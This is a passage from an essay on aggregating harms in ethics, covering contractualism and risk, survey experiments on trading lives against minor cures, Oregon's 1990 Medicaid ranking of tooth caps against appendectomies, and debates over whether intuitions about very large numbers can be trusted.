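1. Contractualism tells us to prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones.
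2. Similarly, it tells us to reduce a few large risks rather than any number of tiny ones. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, we should save Amy, although helping the others would save more lives on average.
3. Bednets reduce some people's risk of death by much more than efforts to prevent human extinction do.

On this view, people who don't yet exist have especially weak claims, because any particular possible person is extremely unlikely ever to be born. Rethink Priorities concedes that preventing extinction could still come first if the danger to people alive today were high enough and a donation could reduce it enough.

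One reader objected that the same reasoning counts against bednets. Suppose Mary will certainly die unless someone spends a billion dollars on her cure. The money could instead buy more than 300 million bednets, which might save tens or hundreds of thousands of lives. But each net reduces one person's risk of death by a fraction of a percent, so Mary has by far the strongest claim. Bob Fischer, one of the post's two writers, replied that philanthropists can use contractualism to choose among the options they take seriously, and that every moral theory has some terrible implications. His reply may be a reason to give contractualism some weight, but it doesn't explain why Mary should not get the billion dollars.

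Another reader suggested a better defence of bednets, which is that any risk of death, however small, is relevant to a certain death. Hundreds of millions of small risks could then together outweigh Mary's claim. But Arthur's 100 million people also face a risk of death, so their claims would add up too, and the research would come before the ten patients.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, accepts that result while still assuming limited aggregation. Rejecting it would greatly worsen the problem that Bob Johnson's leg posed for views based on individual prospects. If a trillion people will die, chosen by lottery from a large enough population, such views would imply that we should save one man's left hand rather than the trillion lives. Francis concludes that small risks of death must be relevant to deaths that are certain.

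An example from Curran raises a problem for the view that we should decide which harms are relevant before discounting them for risk. A new flight path would save many passengers a lot of time, but it crosses a remote island and creates a tiny risk that a falling plane will kill the only inhabitant. If we first compare the passengers' convenience with the islander's death, the convenience is irrelevant, and no amount of saved time could justify the route.

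## What do people judge, and are those judgements reliable?

Curran's flight path is a problem for a theory only if the airline really is permitted to use it, and most people would say it is simply because that seems obvious. Much of the case against full aggregation rests on similar reactions, which philosophers often assume everyone shares. Tomlin quotes Larry Temkin's remark that "virtually all agree" it would be worse for fifty people to have AIDS, quadriplegia or severe psychosis than for virtually any number to have a minor nosebleed or a short, mild headache. Researchers have tested claims like this by asking people to choose between curing a few serious illnesses and curing many minor ones.

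### Refusals to trade

Health economists use a method called the person trade-off, in which they ask, for example, how many people a program would have to cure of a bad knee to be as worthwhile as one that saves ten lives. Some people give a number, but others say no number would be enough, an answer that is incompatible with full aggregation.

*Balancing small against large burdens* (Voorhoeve, 2018) reviews the earlier studies. In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 university students about saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 40% said that no number of people cured of a small cyst on the hand would equal that benefit. Only about 5% said the same about a meningioma, a benign growth around the brain that causes severe headaches. In 2007 Laura Damschroder and colleagues put similar choices to 827 Americans. When the choice was between curing ten people of quadriplegia and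 curing up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, 40% always chose the ten. Only 7% always did so when the larger group had paraplegia. Of those who still chose the smaller group over a million people, 59% said that no number of people in the world would change their minds.

Ubel and colleagues asked about the size of the benefit, but someone could think that curing enough cysts is a greater benefit and still think it wrong to let ten people die for it. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) therefore asked what a health director should choose, and analysed answers from 389 people in the United Kingdom. One program would cure 100 people of a fatal disorder, and the other would cure people of either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. For the nail disease, 71% said that no number of cures would outweigh curing the 100 people, compared with 13% for paraplegia.

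The same survey had a result that almost no theory predicts. When each program would cure 100 people, 39% gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority, although they had rated the fatal disorder as worse. Leaving out people who thought the two were nearly as bad lowers this to 29%. On that narrower count, the answers divide as follows:

| View that fits the person's answers | Share of respondents |
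|---|---|
| Limited aggregation | 33% |
| Full aggregation | 12% |
| Always helping the worst off first | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

Taurek's view could explain some of the answers in the last row, since he would let a bystander side with either group if the lesser harm is serious enough. Others may be protests against having to choose. Damschroder and colleagues found that people who were outraged by the idea of rationing were more likely to give two unequal illnesses equal priority. The share who did so was 43% when the researchers asked which group would benefit more, but 12% when they reminded people that the other group would go untreated. An answer of "no number" could also be a protest, so these surveys may overstate how many people have considered adding up harms and rejected it.

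### Three experiments

In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff recruited 383 Americans for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 324 who passed checks of attention and understanding.

In the first experiment, 77 people considered a doctor who can afford one new operating room. Every three months, the doctor could use it to treat either ten patients with one illness or a larger number with a milder one. Participants either typed the number of milder cases that would justify treating those instead or ticked a box saying that no number would. They did this for every pairing of four conditions: acute appendicitis, a meningioma, chronic knee damage and a cyst on the hand. The table shows how many people ticked the box.

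| Ten patients with | Against meningiomas | Against knee damage | Against cysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute appendicitis | 68% | 82% | 94% |
| A meningioma | | 56% | 82% |
| Knee damage | | | 86% |

Only 3% named a number every time, as full aggregation requires. Another 39% never named one, and 58% did so in some cases but not in others. Kneer and Viehoff count this last group as supporting partial aggregation, but it includes anyone who gave mixed answers. 32% named a number of meningiomas that would outweigh ten deaths, and 6% named a number of cysts. So between 26% and 32% gave the answers that defenders of limited aggregation usually want, accepting the trade for meningiomas but not for cysts. This is close to the 36% in Ubel's study and the 33% in the British survey. Refusing to trade lives for trivial cures is very common, but only about a third of people refuse that trade and also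 accept one for cures of serious conditions.

The second experiment, with 109 people, tested whether people think a minor benefit may break a tie between two lives. A cobra has bitten both Ms Smith and Ms Jones, and Sally has only one dose of antidote. Ms Jones's husband also has a mild headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally has an aspirin for him. Participants could tell her to save Ms Smith, to save Ms Jones and cure the headache, or to toss a coin, and 55% chose the coin. Other participants read that a mosquito had infected the husband with a disease that would give him a mild headache about once a week unless Sally treated him immediately. In this group, 22% chose the coin and 67% told Sally to save Ms Jones and treat her husband.

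Kneer and Viehoff take the first result as support for Kamm's view that a sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. It therefore counts against procedures that match up the strongest claims and let whatever is left over decide. But only about half of the 109 participants answered each version, so 55% is a thin majority. The second result shows how quickly the judgement changes, since most participants would let a weekly mild headache decide which woman survives. Yet probably few of them think that enough such headaches could outweigh a life. If so, they think a harm can be too small to outweigh a death but large enough to break a tie between two deaths.

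The third experiment tested Voorhoeve's view that a harm counts against a death only if someone is morally permitted to spare herself that harm rather than save a stranger's life. First, 138 people considered a hospital near a sawmill that could use extra money to save either many severed fingers or the life of one patient with a head injury. Of these, 66% said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life. Participants then imagined that only they could rescue Jones from a burning building, and picked the worst injury they would be morally required to accept to do so. The options ranged from no injury to anything short of death, and included a bruised ankle and a lost finger.

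On Voorhoeve's explanation, people who think no number of fingers can outweigh a life should also think they must give up a finger to save Jones, while people who would save enough fingers instead of a life should think they may keep theirs. About 60% of each group answered this way, but many people who wouldn't let any number of fingers outweigh a life thought they could let Jones die to save one of their own. The rank correlation between the two sets of answers was only 0.16, just short of statistical significance, though a simpler comparison of who would give up a finger was significant. The results give Voorhoeve's explanation slight support at best. They can't refute it, as Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge, because he is proposing which judgements are correct, and people may be wrong about what they owe to Jones.

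### Tooth caps and appendicitis in Oregon

Oregon tried to apply full aggregation to a real health budget. In 1989 its legislature created a commission to rank medical treatments for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. According to DiPrete and Coffman's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, the commission first used a formula that compared each treatment's cost with its expected benefit. Its 1990 list ranked tooth caps above surgery for acute appendicitis, which is fatal if untreated. After a public outcry, the commission abandoned the formula.

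The physician David Hadorn published the figures for both treatments in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). A benefit of 1 is the difference between death and full health for one year.

| Treatment | Benefit per year | Years it lasts | Cost | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | 0.08 | 4 | $38.10 | About $119 |
| Appendectomy | 0.97 | 48 | $5,744 | About $123 |

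The two treatments almost tied. If a cap had cost $40, its cost per unit would have been $125, and the appendectomy would have come first. At $100 a cap, the appendectomy would have been far ahead.

The commission's data were much too rough to support such a close comparison. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, reports that the physician David Eddy blamed errors in the cost data and vague descriptions of health states, among other things. For example, *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* shows that the health scale Oregon adapted put a lisp in the same category as being unable to speak. In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues compared the 1990 list with published estimates of the treatments' cost-effectiveness and found a correlation of −0.08. If the list had ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness, the correlation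 should have been strongly positive. So measurement error can easily explain why caps came out above appendectomies.

It doesn't explain why caps could rank above appendectomies at all. On the commission's figures, one appendectomy cost as much as about 150 caps, and under the formula, slightly improving 150 people's teeth counted for a little more than saving one person's life. Better data or extra weight for severe illness would change how many caps it takes to outweigh a life, but some number would still be enough. A Norwegian committee has proposed counting benefits to people with large health burdens three times as much as benefits to people with small ones. With that weighting, a cap would have to cost less than about $13 to rank above the appendectomy.

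The commissioners objected to this feature as well as to the data. DiPrete and Coffman report that all of them disagreed with a list on which cheap treatments for unimportant conditions, such as crooked teeth from thumb-sucking, outranked costlier treatments for very serious ones. The commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories, ranked the categories by importance, and considered effectiveness and cost mainly within each. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and restore full health came first. But the commission didn't give saving lives strict priority, since maternity care ranked above treatments that prevent death but don't restore full health.

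Voorhoeve suggests that the public outcry came partly from people who reject the idea that many tiny burdens can outweigh a few great ones. That is possible, but people who merely wanted to give severe illness more weight would have been outraged too. So would people moved by what the ethicist Albert Jonsen called the rule of rescue, the urge to save anyone who is about to die. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* uses Oregon as an example of this urge. Someone who followed the urge would treat the patient with appendicitis, but would also save one dying patient rather than prevent many later deaths. Full and limited aggregation both reject that second choice.

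### Can anyone picture the numbers?

Even if nearly everyone thinks that no number of cysts can outweigh a life, they could all be making the same mistake. John Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that there is no reason to trust intuitions about very large numbers, because nobody has an intuitive grasp of them. Huemer similarly argues in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) that once numbers are large enough, they all affect the imagination in much the same way. Someone who tries to imagine a billion headaches may then feel no worse than if she had imagined a million, and may conclude that the extra headaches don't matter.

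A study by William Desvousges and colleagues from the early 1990s shows how little numbers can affect people's answers. They asked how much people would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by only 10%. The researchers also described these numbers as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population, which may have made them sound more alike. People may also decide how much they can spare for birds before they consider how many it would save.

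The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the argument about large numbers in a 2007 blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3↑↑↑3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in their eye. That number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than 7.6 trillion threes. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. If one speck were only as bad as a trillionth of a second of torture, about 1.6 × 10²¹ specks would match the fifty years, and 3↑↑↑3 is far larger than that. People who choose the specks may be comparing the torture with one speck, or with one for each person in a crowded stadium. But readers who think such a speck does no harm at all can also choose the specks without rejecting aggregation.

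Voorhoeve finds a gap in the psychological explanation. Even if each additional cured cyst feels less important than the last, enough cures would eventually feel more important than ten lives unless their total felt importance has an upper limit. Research on people's sense of number doesn't support such a limit. Young children put 3 halfway between 0 and 10 on a line, which suggests a roughly logarithmic scale, and logarithms grow slowly but without limit. Older children with more schooling put 3 in the right place.

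The survey answers may not support this reply. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of headaches feels one step worse, and a death feels thirty steps worse than a single headache. Then 10³⁰ headaches would feel as bad as a death. Someone who felt this way might well tick "no number" because she would never think of typing a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

### Judging every number at once

Critics of full aggregation can also reply that their judgement doesn't depend on picturing a crowd, because it concerns every number at once. A person can know that a sum of even numbers is always even without imagining a trillion of them, but she knows this because there is a proof. Zhang's claim that the value of a life disables the reason to cure a headache, if true, could support the critics' judgement in a similar way. Without some such reason, the judgement about every number may just come from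 imagining a large crowd, noticing that a larger one feels no different, and concluding that size never matters, which is the mistake Broome and Huemer describe.

Doubts about large numbers also apply to the sequence from death to headaches. With thirty tenfold steps, the last one compares 10²⁹ people with 10³⁰, and nobody can picture either crowd. A utilitarian can say that nobody needs to, because the step relies only on a ratio, with ten times as many people suffering something slightly milder. But that is also a general judgement, so a utilitarian who relies on it can't dismiss the critic's judgement just for being general.

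Many people apparently don't share the intuitions that make small steps seem obvious to philosophers, even for the early steps, which involve smaller numbers and should be easier to judge. In Kneer and Viehoff's first experiment, 56% of participants said that no number of damaged knees could outweigh ten meningiomas, although these two conditions were closer in rated severity than any other pair. Harsanyi's theorem avoids large crowds, but applying it to headaches means judging a tiny risk of death, and a chance of one in ten million is no easier to picture than ten million people.

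Widespread agreement is good evidence only if whatever causes it tends to make people right. Nearly everyone who looks at an optical illusion, for example, makes the same error. Kneer and Viehoff found no link between "no number" answers and education, knowledge of philosophy or a reflective style of thinking. This is some evidence against blaming the answers on philosophical training or haste, though they tested only 77 people and could have missed a modest effect.

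Voorhoeve proposes that the answers come from sympathy. We can imagine being one person with a cyst, or one person who is dying, but we can't imagine being a million people at once. When we take up each person's point of view in turn, we see that even the person with the cyst should want the dying person to come first. Voorhoeve thinks this could vindicate the judgement, because it shows respect for each person. But this sympathy ignores numbers, so on its own it also gives no reason to save five lives rather than one. Whether it is reliable when the harms are very unequal depends on whether we should compare people one at a time in such cases, which is what the two sides disagree about.

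The two explanations make different predictions. If people merely feel that the value of curing cysts levels off, each option has a fixed value for them, and their choices shouldn't form a cycle. If they judge each claim by what it competes with, their choices might form a cycle like the one with deaths, paraplegia and lost fingers. Voorhoeve suggests looking for such a cycle. Finding one would count against the explanation from large numbers, though a utilitarian could say that the cycle is a sign that people are confused.
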